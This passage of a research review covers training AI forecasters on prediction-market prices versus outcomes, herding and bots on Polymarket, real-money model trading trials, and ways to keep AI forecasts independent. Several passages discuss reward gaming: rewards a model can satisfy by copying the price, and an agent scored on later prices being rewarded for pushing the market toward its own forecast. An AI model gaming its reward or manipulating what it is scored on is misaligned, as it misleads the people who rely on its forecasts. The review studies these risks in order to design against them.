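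That result exaggerates the advantage of prices, because the noise-free target was the exact truth. A market price is an estimate with its own errors, and the simulation had no version with a slightly wrong target.

An attempt to train on real outcomes also failed. Levy used resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus and let the models read old versions of Wikipedia articles, but they ended up forecasting 50 per cent for every question. In a note from October 2026, Levy regrets leaving the division by the spread in the outcome-based training and believes that this weakens those results. That division normally pushes forecasts towards 0 and 1, so it may not fully explain why the models always forecast 50 per cent.

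The same note reports that eight of 1,024 summaries leaked the current Polymarket price or a figure close to it, four of them in the set behind the table above. Levy calculates that these four could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039, which averages their effect over all 512 questions. If all four were among the 128 test questions, the limit would be 0.16, still smaller than the gap of about 0.2 between the 1.5B model and Claude. Levy also regrets that the test questions did not come from a later period than the training questions.

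### Training on outcomes

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, removed the division by the spread and got outcome training to work. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions, with news headlines from before a randomly chosen forecast date, and later added 100,000 questions that a language model generated from news. They trained on each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes taught the model the answers.

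With standard GRPO, 39 per cent of forecasts were below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, the model answered exactly 0. Removing the division cut that share to 8 per cent, but some answers then switched to Chinese or turned into gibberish until the researchers added penalties for this.

On 1,265 later questions, the best version, which combined seven forecasts, had a Brier score of 0.190. The untrained model scored 0.215, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202, and Polymarket's price scored 0.151. Training on outcomes made a small model more accurate than a large one, but still much less accurate than the market.

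The model could still have known things the market did not. The researchers simulated buying one contract on each question, on whichever side the model thought was underpriced, at the last quoted price plus one cent. The bets cost $433 and made a $52 profit. Nearly all of it came from questions priced between 0.40 and 0.60, where the model's side won 11.8 percentage points more often than the price implied. When the market was confident, the model did no better than chance. TimeSeek's models, which had no such training, also did best against the market when prices were uncertain. Some of the profit may have come from stale quotes, since the test included any market with some trading.

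Later studies have extended the method to other models. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on outcomes and improved its Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions from 0.247 to 0.179. A related model seven times as large scored 0.211. Because these comparisons are between models, they don't show whether the forecasts would improve Metaculus's own consensus.

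The most relevant result for independence comes from the forecasting company Mantic, in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on the outcomes of about 10,000 questions. The model's score on a Metaculus tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8, where 0 is the score for always saying 50 per cent and 100 is perfect. The trained model was then level with the best general models but made different mistakes. The best combination of five forecasts used two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Combining GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro helped little because their forecasts were so similar. Mantic appears to have chosen the combination on the same questions it used to score it, which would inflate the result. It also did not train a second copy on prices, so we can't tell how much of the independence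 came from training on outcomes.

In all these studies except Levy's Wikipedia run, the model learned to reason over news that somebody else had gathered. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let the model search during training, using more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and filters meant to block later information. The model's calibration improved by 30 to 40 per cent, and its searches per forecast fell from 3.8 to 2.25. It also beat four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5. But if its score of 0.254 is an ordinary Brier score, it did slightly worse than a forecaster who always says 50 per cent, who would score 0.25.

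Levy has also moved to outcomes. The post *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* describes training on prices as quick and stable but says that the gains carried over poorly to other kinds of question. Levy suspects that heavily traded questions attract so much online commentary that a model learns to find somebody's forecast instead of working out its own, which doesn't help on a question nobody has written about. If so, a price reward would teach copying even to a model that is never shown a price. The post gives no measurements to support this guess. One could test it by removing published forecasts from the search results and comparing how much accuracy a price-trained model and an outcome-trained model lose.

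Developers can also reduce noise without using prices. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a model to predict the winner during American football games. Rewarding it based on the results of individual games failed. They then scored it against how often teams in similar positions had won in the past, and a 7-billion-parameter model became as well calibrated as the betting market without seeing any odds. This method needs thousands of comparable situations, which are available for football but not for merger reviews or elections.

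### Using both targets

In a position paper, Lee and colleagues argue that a model trained only on prices will struggle to surpass them, and that the forecasts of a model trained only on outcomes may drift towards 0 and 100 per cent. They therefore recommend rewarding the model on both prices and outcomes. One suggestion is to score the model on outcomes and penalise it for straying from the price, with a smaller penalty where few people trade. This is the mixture derived above, with λ depending on the market.

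A reward based on both the market price and the outcome can still favor copying the price. Lee and colleagues describe a scheme that Halawi and colleagues used in 2024, which counted a forecast as correct if it lay within 15 points of the price in the direction of the outcome. With a price of 0.60, the correct range was 0.60 to 0.75 if the event happened and 0.45 to 0.60 if it did not. If the endpoints count, a forecast of exactly 0.60 falls in both ranges, so a model that knew the price could always be marked correct by copying it.

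Another suggestion is to score today's forecast against a later price. If traders learn about the quorum next month, next month's price will reflect it, and the model is rewarded for finding out now. But the later price will also reflect any fads among traders in the meantime. A model trained this way learns to predict where the market is going, which is useful for front-running as well as forecasting.

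In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to correct other models' forecasts, using 7,824 Metaculus and Polymarket questions. The training target combined the outcome with the spread of people's forecasts or, for Polymarket, the spread of prices over the market's life. Including these forecasts and prices in the target consistently made the corrected forecasts better at separating events that happened from those that did not. This supports the argument that prices carry a useful signal, but it does not show that the forecasts add information to the market, because a model can improve on this measure just by learning what traders usually think.

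### When AI agents set the price

AI agents now help set market prices, and developers may train the next agents on those prices. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that prices used as rewards may reflect herding and participants' errors. If some of those participants are AI agents, a new model can learn the errors of earlier ones.

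A small model shows when this would matter. Suppose agents have a share w of the influence on the price, and people, who are right on average and ignore the price, have the rest. Each generation of agents learns to match the prices of the one before, but is also too optimistic by b, perhaps because the agents all rely on the same upbeat news summaries. If the price was too high by e in one generation, the error in the next is w(e + b). Over many generations it settles at

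$$\frac{wb}{1-w}$$

When agents put weight λ on the price and the rest on outcomes, the denominator becomes 1 − λw. With an optimism of two percentage points, the errors in points are:

| Agents' share of influence | First generation | Long run, trained on prices | Long run, half and half | Long run, trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
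| 0.9 | 1.8 | 18.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

The loop is harmless while people dominate the price but becomes serious once agents do. An old error fades if no generation adds to it, but at w = 0.9 it takes about seven generations to halve. The table probably overstates the danger in a real-money market, where agents that hold a price 18 points too high lose money to anyone who bets against them, and so lose influence. The table may understate the danger if people also start following the price. Outcome training would do better than the last column suggests, since the outcomes would gradually correct the optimism itself.

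All of this is conjecture for prediction markets. Xu and colleagues conclude that existing evaluations have not established any effect of forecasts on the things they forecast, and in *Future-as-Label* Turtel and colleagues say they did not evaluate feedback after deployment. Evidence from elsewhere is suggestive. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes algorithms that predict house prices, influence those prices, and then learn from them. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues, but does not measure, that automated systems reading the same prediction-market prices will react faster and more alike, which would strengthen this kind of feedback.

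An agent scored on market prices can also be rewarded for influencing them. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the example of a system that predicts share prices and is scored on the prices traders set after seeing its prediction. If people trust it enough, a prediction that a company will be worthless can bankrupt the company and earn a perfect score. In a prediction market, an agent that trades today and is scored against tomorrow's price could get a good score by pushing the price to its own forecast. Scoring it against the outcome is safer because the agent would find it much harder to influence the event itself, such as a regulator's approval of a merger.

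Outcome labels can still contain AI errors when a language model decides what happened. *Future-as-Label* used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to resolve its generated questions from later news, and discarded those Gemini could not settle with confidence. If Gemini confidently misread a kind of event, the trained model would learn the error, and a test set resolved in the same way would not reveal it. The human-written Metaculus questions are the better check.

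## Records from live markets and forecasting platforms

Live trading records, unlike laboratory games, rarely show whether traders copied one another or read the same news. Two field experiments address this problem by randomly changing either what forecasters see or the market price. Neither was designed to study AI, but together they measure how copying affects a real consensus and how long a wrong price lasts. The evidence on AI agents comes from observing accounts and scores, and is weaker.

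### Hiding the consensus on Estimize

Estimize is a website where anyone can forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share, and it publishes the average as a consensus. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) examined 38,115 forecasts that 2,516 users made there between March 2012 and March 2015. About a third of the users were financial professionals. According to the site's logs, users had spent more than five seconds on the page with the current consensus before submitting about 36 per cent of the forecasts.

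Looking at the page made individual forecasts more accurate but the consensus less accurate. For the same company, forecasts by users who had looked were 0.7 cents per share closer to actual earnings, or 0.3 cents after allowing for differences between users. But when Da and Huang averaged the two groups separately for each earnings announcement, the average of those who had not looked was closer 59 per cent of the time. Looking also made forecasts more alike, and for the average this loss of variety outweighed the gain in individual accuracy.

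Da and Huang also estimated how much weight users gave to their own evidence, compared with the weight that would minimize each user's expected error. Their regression implies that users who had not looked at the page gave their evidence about 1.7 times that ideal weight, and users who had looked gave it about 1.2 times. Looking at the page therefore reduced users' overconfidence, which improved their scores. But the average of the forecasts had benefited from that overconfidence, because it put more private evidence into each forecast.

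People may look at the page mainly when they know little, which would make it seem more harmful than it is. Da and Huang therefore ran an experiment with Estimize in the second and third quarters of 2015. For randomly chosen stocks, the site hid the consensus and other users' forecasts from randomly chosen users. The researchers paired each blind forecast with the nearest one made within 24 hours by a user who could see the full page. Both groups had access to the same public news, so a difference between their averages suggests that seeing other forecasts influenced users. One weakness is that blind users were more likely to submit a forecast, although the two groups had similar track records.

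The blind consensus was closer to the truth in 62 of 103 announcements. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in forty, so the evidence is decent but weaker than the paper's reported p-value, below 0.0001, suggests.

In a pilot with 13 stocks, the site restored the full page as soon as a user submitted a blind forecast, then let the user revise it. Seeing the page roughly halved the weight users put on their own evidence. The blind consensus was more accurate than the revised one on ten stocks and less accurate on two. Most of those ten differences were tiny, while on Gilead the revised consensus was closer by 2.9 cents. Averaged over all 13 stocks, the two consensuses had almost the same error.

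Estimize switched to blind forecasts in November 2015. Da and Huang compared its consensus with that of Wall Street analysts on the same 1,641 stocks, before the experiments and in the year after the switch. Estimize's consensus was more accurate 56.7 per cent of the time before and 64.1 per cent after, though other things may have changed on the site in the meantime. For stocks with more than 30 forecasts, the gain was only four percentage points and could have been due to chance.

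Blind users could still see the Wall Street consensus, which Da and Huang left on the page to give them a starting point. A user could submit that number without making their own forecast. Similarly, an AI agent that cannot see today's market price could copy a rival site's forecast if one turns up in its search results.

The logs also recorded whose forecasts people viewed. The most-viewed users were no more accurate than others, yet the final consensus tended to move toward their forecasts. The consensus was less accurate when those users were optimistic about a company whose share price had been falling.

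### How long a random error lasts

The experiment on 817 markets that Galanis cites, Rasooly and Rozzi's *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), measured how quickly traders correct an arbitrary price change. Rasooly and Rozzi placed bets on the play-money site Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024. They bought "yes" in a randomly chosen third of the markets until the price rose by five percentage points, bought "no" in another third until it fell by five, and left the rest alone. They avoided markets where this would have cost more than 200 units of play money, worth about $2 in donations to charity.

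The bets created a ten-point gap between the first two groups. The gap would have closed if traders had recognised the bets as noise.

| Time since the bets | Remaining gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One week | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

The 60-day figure has a 95 per cent interval of about 2.9 to 8.2 points, so the error clearly persisted, but its size is uncertain.

Copying could explain this, since a trader who takes the price as evidence will not correct it. But Rasooly and Rozzi's model produces a lasting error without any copying. Its eleven traders, who have fixed beliefs and equal wealth, undo only about 40 per cent of a random price move because each dislikes risk and limits the size of their bet against it. If traders also shift their beliefs towards the price, less of the error disappears, and if they adopt the price completely, none does. We cannot tell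 from the experiment alone which mechanism was at work.

When a market's question was also open on Metaculus, 47 per cent of the error had gone after a week, compared with 23 per cent otherwise. That fits the idea that traders rely less on the price when they can find another estimate, although only 9 per cent of the markets were on Metaculus and the difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Markets with more traders also recovered faster, losing 33 per cent of the error in a week, compared with 17 per cent for those with fewer. If copying does explain part of the delay, an agent's effect depends on which number it copies. An agent that traded Manifold's prices towards Metaculus's would have helped to remove the error, while one that copied Manifold's own price would have left it in place.

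Automated traders looking for mispriced contracts already did a large share of Manifold's trading at the time, but the errors persisted. A five-point move on a minor question looks much like one caused by someone's honest opinion, so a program would have needed its own estimate to recognise it as a mistake.

Starting in December 2024, the researchers repeated the experiment in 110 markets where traders could redeem winnings for dollars, this time moving prices by four points. Prices again recovered in part, and the markets pushed up stayed above those pushed down throughout the recording period of about a week. Each bet cost the researchers $15.72 on average. The markets in the main experiment averaged 27 traders, so the results apply to questions of modest interest. Far more people are ready to bet against a mistake in a contract on a presidential election.

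### The 3 per cent of accounts that move prices

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read, so researchers can follow each account from bet to bet. *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), by Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung, uses these records to study 1.72 million accounts and about $13.8 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025.

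According to LeCompte, *Wisdom of a Few?* classed 3.1 per cent of accounts as skilled and another 0.1 per cent as market makers. Together these accounts took more than 30 per cent of all profits. In later data, 44 per cent of the skilled accounts still counted as skilled, far more than expected by chance. The Jerusalem Post reports that skilled accounts tended to react first to news and to push prices towards the eventual outcome. According to crypto.news, 67 per cent of accounts bore all the losses.

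Older evidence supports the same conclusion. Galanis describes a 2024 study of field markets that used the LMSR, in which Bossaerts and co-authors identified informed traders from trading behaviour alone. They found that these traders were a small minority, that only they earned the profits an informed trader should earn, and that markets containing them forecast better.

If about 54,000 skilled accounts inform Polymarket's prices, it hardly matters whether AI agents lead the other 1.67 million to accept the market price, except that their losses help pay for the skilled accounts' research. The danger is anything that makes the skilled accounts give up.

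An account can be labeled "skilled" for reading a court ruling a minute before others do and trading on it. Its trades move the price sooner but add no evidence that the market would have lacked an hour later. Trading records show who moved the price first, but not whether anybody else knew the same thing. The clearest cases of private evidence look like insider trading. The researchers flagged 1,950 accounts that opened shortly before a single event and went quiet after it. Per dollar, those accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much as skilled traders did, but they were active in too few events to explain the accuracy of the whole platform.

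In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, one of the four researchers reports their related finding that, a day before companies announced their earnings, prediction markets correctly forecast 78 per cent of outcomes, against 62 per cent for analysts. So a market can forecast very well even when it relies on a small minority of its traders.

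The public ledger also makes that minority easy to follow. Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* lists tools that track large traders among the services developing around these markets. Such tools could help a program front-run skilled accounts. The published descriptions of the study include no estimate of how much skilled traders lose this way, although the ledger contains most of the data needed to calculate it.

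### How much of the trading is automated

Bloomberg analysed every Polymarket account active since the start of 2025. The Edge Singapore reports that more than 100,000 accounts had lost at least $1,000, nearly twice as many as had made that much. Most of the winners' profits went to a tiny group of accounts that appeared to be bots, and everyone else lost a combined $131 million. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* reports that bots were 5 per cent of accounts and made 75 per cent of the trading volume.

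Other counts differ. *880 Bots, 9,702 Humans*, by 0xinsider, a company that sells trading data, looked only at accounts that had traded in at least ten markets. It attributed $16.6 billion of the $36.2 billion traded, or 46 per cent, to bots. Polymarket does not label accounts as automated, so analysts have to guess from behaviour. Bitquery (2026), another data company, examined when each account traded and the time between its trades from September 2025 to August 2026, and concluded that very few accounts did most of the trading.

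Concentration is the more reliable measurement because it doesn't require guessing which traders are machines. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) separates makers, who post orders, from takers, who accept them. The top 1 per cent of makers accounted for 84.1 per cent of maker volume, and the top 1 per cent of takers accounted for 69.7 per cent of taker volume.

Even these figures describe accounts rather than people. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that one person may use several accounts and several people may share one. Some of the volume also comes from wash trading, in which traders deal with themselves to make an account or market look busy. Fortune (2025) described a Columbia University study of the practice on Polymarket, where the absence of transaction fees had made it cheap. A program trading with itself raises the bots' share of volume without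 adding or removing any information.

There is no sound figure for Kalshi, because its trade reports carry no user identifier and nobody outside the company can group trades by account. Pew Research Center (2026) studied Polymarket users instead for the same reason. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) puts trading between January 2024 and March 2026 at $24.4 billion on Kalshi and $28.4 billion on Polymarket.

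Many bots look for arbitrage, a profit that does not depend on the outcome, so a high share for bots would not mean a high share for AI forecasters. If "yes" costs 0.48 and "no" costs 0.49, a program can buy both for 0.97 and collect 1 whatever happens. It does not need to forecast the event, and its trades keep related prices consistent. DL News reports a study that found almost $40 million of such profits on Polymarket in one year, of which the three leading accounts made $4.2 million from over 10,200 bets.

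*70% of the profits from the head wallet come from bots* (Jeff, 2026), an article from the investment firm IOSG, repeats Bloomberg's figures of 5 and 75 per cent but argues that AI has not yet taken over. Companies do offer agents that choose their own trades, such as Polystrat, which Finance Magnates describes as trading on Polymarket around the clock. The share of trading volume that comes from language models is unknown. Trading hours and intervals can suggest that a program placed a bet, but they don't show whether a language model or a simple script made the decision.

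### Six models with $10,000 each

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best record of language models trading with real money. The experiment gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and its own positions, and could search the web, take notes and trade. On Kalshi, the models chose from 29 types of market that the researchers had picked. From 9 February, the models also traded on Polymarket, where they could look for markets themselves.

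| Model | Kalshi return | Kalshi trades | Polymarket return | Polymarket trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | −0.1% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20, test version | −20.0% | 424 | −1.9% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | −0.4% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | −2.7% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | −1.8% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 0% | 0 |

Every model lost money on Kalshi, partly because of trading costs, so the losses don't show that their forecasts were useless. Zhang and colleagues note that the gap between buying and selling prices is often 2 to 5 cents. A contract bought at 50 cents that can be sold for only 48 has already lost 4 per cent. At that rate, an agent that picked its trades at random and turned over its whole account six times would lose about 22 per cent. The models closed between 51 and 83 per cent of their positions early, so they often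 paid this cost, as well as fees.

The test was also narrow. Between 71 and 97 per cent of each model's settled positions were on the weather, for which anyone can look up a professional forecast. The models won between 16 and 53 per cent of their settled weather bets, but win rates are hard to interpret without the prices paid, because a contract bought at 10 cents breaks even if it wins one time in ten.

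Zhang and colleagues report that accounts lost an average of 1.1 per cent on Polymarket and 22.6 per cent on Kalshi over the same four weeks. Their table implies a smaller gap, because the Kalshi accounts had already lost an average of 13.8 per cent by 14 February. By 9 March they had lost 24 per cent, which means they lost about 12 per cent of their remaining value between those dates. The smaller losses on Polymarket might come from better choices of market, better prices or less trading.

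The results don't clearly show whether the models were copying the market price. A model that fully accepted the price would have had no reason to trade, so these models were at least acting on disagreement with it. The combination test described earlier could show whether the disagreements held any information, but it needs the models' own probabilities, and the study reports only their trades. The study does include one possible sign of shared error. On 11 February the Grok 4.20 account fell 9 per cent within hours, as several related positions settled against it, and Claude Opus 4.5 had its worst day in the same session. The researchers did not measure how often the models held the same positions.

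Zhang and colleagues say that accounts this small could not noticeably affect prices, so the experiment contains no evidence on whether AI traders make markets better or worse informed. The results are also becoming dated, because all six models are well behind the best of late 2026. When Wang and colleagues tested agents on questions posed as of July, the leading ones matched Polymarket's accuracy when they could search. Reading more pages was associated with larger gains in that test, but the amount of research had no clear relationship with profit in Prediction Arena, perhaps because repeated searches on a question such as tomorrow's temperature return the same forecast.

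### Whether AI errors have reached human forecasters

AI could weaken a human consensus without trading if people consult the same few models before forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this effect on Metaculus.

In the first step, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities, without a search tool, for 568 questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three leaned towards "yes". By the formula for the effective number of forecasters, three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro puts the figure at about 1.3.

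The 0.77 correlation overstates how alike the models are, because forecast errors partly reflect luck in the outcomes, which affects every forecaster. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither had copied the other or knew anything about the questions. Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research on human forecasters, but a fair comparison would need individual people's errors on the same 568 questions.

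The second step used the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a dividing line. For 179 questions that were open on both sides of it, Spiro took the last Metaculus consensus before November and the first one after the end of January 2023. The consensus had tended to move towards the models' forecasts. People who follow the news also move towards the truth, however, and so do the models' forecasts, so the analysis had to separate the two. Spiro estimated

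$$\Delta = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 D$$

where Δ is how far the consensus moved, R is its distance from the eventual outcome before the release, and D is its distance from the models' forecast. The coefficient β₂ is the share of the distance to the models' forecast that the crowd covered, beyond what the outcome explains. It came to 0.023, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.027 to 0.073.

This result is consistent with no effect, but also with the crowd moving 7 per cent of the way towards the models. If the true effect were 0.023, the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting it. By the same calculation, a study would need about 1,300 questions to have the usual 80 per cent chance. The roughly 500 questions that Spiro suggests would be enough would give it a chance of less than one half.

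The timing limits the result even more than the sample size. The later consensus dates from as little as two months after ChatGPT appeared, when few forecasters are likely to have been consulting it regularly. The models that define the pull were also trained on text written after the forecasts. If news in the winter of 2022–23 moved both the crowd and the models' training text in a direction that later proved wrong, the regression would count the crowd's reaction as AI influence. That flaw makes an effect easier to find, and Spiro still found none. However, Metaculus's forecasters are unusually strong, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best of the three models, and had little reason to defer to AI. The site also publishes a median weighted towards recent forecasts, which would hardly move if a minority of forecasters copied AI.

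Spiro then compared people's and models' errors by topic. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT, both overestimated the chance of technology events by 25 percentage points, and their errors across five topics had a correlation of 0.87. On later questions the correlation was −0.28. With only five topics, and as few as six questions in one of them, the change could easily be due to chance.

The earlier match is still useful because it arose before people could have been copying the models. The models more likely learned the bias from text people had written. If so, adding such a model to a human aggregate would reinforce a mistake the aggregate already contains, and someone could easily misread their agreement as independent confirmation.

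### Evidence from the stock market

Stock markets have had automated traders for much longer than prediction markets, and researchers disagree about their effect on prices. Among the main studies Galanis summarises, Hendershott and co-authors (2011) and Brogaard and co-authors (2014) found that algorithmic and high-frequency trading made trading easier and helped prices absorb information. But Weller (2018) found that algorithmic trading can lead traders to gather less information, so that prices reflect less about the underlying companies.

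Both findings can be true. The first two studies are about how well prices absorb what traders have found out, and Weller's is about how much traders try to find out. A fast algorithm can get a news release into the price within seconds. By reading other people's orders, it can also leave an analyst with less reason to visit the factory a month before the release. The IMF's observation that prices settle faster after Federal Reserve minutes are published is about how well prices absorb information, and it gives no reason to expect more research in the weeks before publication.

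More recent work is closer to AI but does not settle the matter. Galanis cites Dugast and Foucault, who showed in 2025 that abundant data makes prices more informative. He also cites a 2026 study by Sheng and co-authors, which found that hedge funds that had adopted generative AI earned 2 to 4 per cent more a year in abnormal returns than those that had not. Prices improve if the extra returns came from evidence that the market would otherwise have missed. But the returns could equally have come from trading before slower investors on evidence that prices were about to reflect anyway. Better-run funds may also have adopted AI sooner, which could explain some of the difference.

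## Building AI forecasters that stay independent

One objection to keeping AI forecasters independent is that ignoring the market price makes them less accurate, since the price is usually the best single piece of evidence about a question. Bridgewater's system scored better with the price than without it. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) reports a similar benefit in markets on whether executives would mention a given word during an earnings call. Language models made better-calibrated forecasts when the prompt presented the market probability as a baseline to evaluate, and mixing the models' forecasts with the price improved accuracy.

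The objection is right that a decision-maker, such as a supplier deciding whether to insure against a merger, should use the most accurate probability available, whoever found the evidence. But a forecast that already includes the price is hard for anyone else to use. If the price is 0.60 and an agent submits 0.65, nobody can tell whether it found strong evidence and discounted it heavily or found weak evidence and took it at face value. An aggregator that averages the 0.65 with the price also counts the price twice.

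### Two forecasts instead of one

An agent can serve both purposes by making two forecasts. It first researches the question without access to the consensus and records a probability, along with the evidence behind it. It then sees the price and makes a final forecast. The decision-maker uses the final forecast, and the aggregator uses the blind one. Since the final forecast can draw on everything, the only drawbacks are an extra model call and the work of keeping the consensus out of the initial research. The blind forecast has to come first because an agent that has already seen the price can't reliably reconstruct the forecast it would have made without it.

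When the agent makes its final forecast, it has to judge whether the price already reflects its evidence. An agent that saved a dated list of its evidence can check each item against the price history. For example, if the regulator lost its quorum on Tuesday and the price has not moved since Monday, traders have probably missed the news, but if the price fell by 20 points on Tuesday afternoon, they have probably already reacted to it.

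The operator can also use a formula for the mixing, such as the weighted average from the combination test. Simple averages do well. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) combined the forecasts of twelve models on 31 Metaculus questions, and the result was statistically indistinguishable from the forecast of a crowd of 925 people. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that averaging human and machine forecasts was more accurate still.

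### Keeping the price out of the research

The easiest precaution is to block prediction market sites. Alur and colleagues blocked the largest ones whenever their system was supposed to work without the price. But newspapers still quote odds, and other sites republish them. When Levy had a model summarise the news about market questions, just under 1 per cent of the summaries revealed the current price or something close to it. Even a rate this low matters because agents read many documents. If each document had a 0.8 per cent chance of quoting the price, an agent that read 30 documents would see it on about one question in five.

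The operator can therefore have a separate model delete quoted odds from each document before the forecaster reads it. The closest thing to a test of such a filter is an audit of Alur and colleagues' checker, which looks for facts from after the forecast date and ignores odds. Among 502 search results, the checker caught 16 of the 25 that contained such facts and wrongly flagged 65 that didn't. Odds should be easier to catch, because they usually appear as a percentage next to the name of a market.

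Phrases such as "analysts see the deal as almost certain" are harder to handle. Deleting them all removes real evidence, since an analyst may have spoken to the regulator, but keeping them lets in part of the consensus. A reasonable compromise is for the operator to delete market prices and forecast aggregates but keep the reasons that individual experts give.

Researchers can avoid live search when testing forecasters. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired 1,568 resolved Polymarket events with a fixed archive of 18.8 million dated news articles. Access to research tools improved the Brier scores of all 12 models they tested, but every model was still less accurate than the market. Researchers could remove market odds from a fixed archive once and reuse the clean version in every test. A live forecaster still needs filters because it has to search current news.

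No filter can remove what a model learned in training. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's knowledge, but Paleka and colleagues warn against relying on it. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it did not know when Presidents Biden and Xi had met that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that this may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a November visit. Only a model's release date is a firm limit, because a model whose weights no longer change cannot have learned a later price.

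What a model remembers from training can greatly affect its test results. Douven found that the accuracy gap between large commercial models and small ones shrank from 35.8 to 8.9 per cent on questions that resolved after every model's stated cutoff. The large models had probably learned about outcomes, and models can learn old prices in the same way. An operator who wants forecasts made without knowledge of market prices should use only questions that opened after the model's release. That rules out many long-running questions, including some of the most important ones. It also doesn't help with a model trained to match prices, because that model has learned how traders usually think about a whole class of questions.

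An operator can check how much a forecaster relies on odds by planting false ones. If the question is about a merger, for example, the operator could take a random half of the runs and add a sentence to one article saying that traders put the chance of the merger at 85 per cent. If those forecasts come out higher than the rest, the agent will also follow any real odds that get past the filter.

### Scoring a forecast against the price

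An ordinary accuracy score rewards copying, because the price is usually accurate. Subtracting the price's own score removes the reward. If S(p, x) is the score of forecast p when the outcome is x, with higher scores better, and m is the price, the forecaster earns

$$S(p,x) - S(m,x)$$

If we subtract the market price's score from the forecaster's, a copier that submits p = m scores zero on every question. With the Brier score (taken as negative, so that higher is better) and a price of 0.60, a forecast of 0.80 scores 0.16 − 0.04 = +0.12 if the event happens and 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 if it does not. Subtracting the price's score does not change which forecast is best for the forecaster, so it still maximizes its expected score by reporting the probability it believes.

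An LMSR market already pays traders this way, using the logarithmic score. To move the price of "yes" from m to p, a trader buys

$$b\log\frac{p}{m} + b\log\frac{1-m}{1-p}$$

contracts and pays the second of these terms. If the event happens, each contract pays 1, which leaves a profit of b log(p/m). If it does not, the trader loses what the contracts cost, so the result is b log((1 − p)/(1 − m)). Both are b times the difference between the logarithmic scores of p and m. With b = 100, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.60 earns 18.2 or loses 22.3, as in the earlier example.

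*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) used the Brier version to score five AI agents on about 350 Polymarket questions between January and April 2026. Each agent sealed its forecasts so that the others could not copy them. It combined the forecasts with a secret random number, turned the result into a short code and published only the code. After the deadline, it published the forecasts and the secret number so that anyone could recompute the code and check that nothing had changed. The agents could still see market prices, because they had a tool for looking up each market's price history.

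Claude Opus 4.5 beat the price by 0.0049, GPT-5.2 by 0.0041 and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.0034, but none of these leads was statistically significant. GLM-4.7 finished 0.0077 behind the price. Its published reasoning suggested that it mostly followed the price, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov conclude that it had added noise. By their calculation, 350 questions are enough to detect an edge of 0.02 for an agent that typically differs from the price by 15 points. But such an agent cannot expect to gain more than 0.0225 (0.15²), so it would have to be right almost every time it disagreed to have an edge of 0.02. Detecting an edge of 0.005 would take about 5,600 questions.

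This score suits the final forecast but not the blind one. In busy markets, Bridgewater's forecasts were less accurate than the price, but combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone. A sponsor who used this score to pay for blind forecasts would penalise a forecaster like this for not repeating information already in the price, even though it adds new information.

The rule also pays many agents for one discovery. Suppose the price is 0.60 and a newspaper article raises the correct estimate to 0.69. If a hundred agents read it and submit 0.69, each can expect to earn 1.83 with b = 100, so the site pays 183 for one article. In an LMSR market, the price used for scoring changes after each trade, so the first agent to trade would move it to 0.69 and take the 1.83, leaving nothing for the other ninety-nine. But this pays the fastest reader, who may have added very little.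 Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1971, as Chen and colleagues recall, that trading early on news that would come out anyway is privately profitable but has little social value.

### Paying for the difference a forecaster makes

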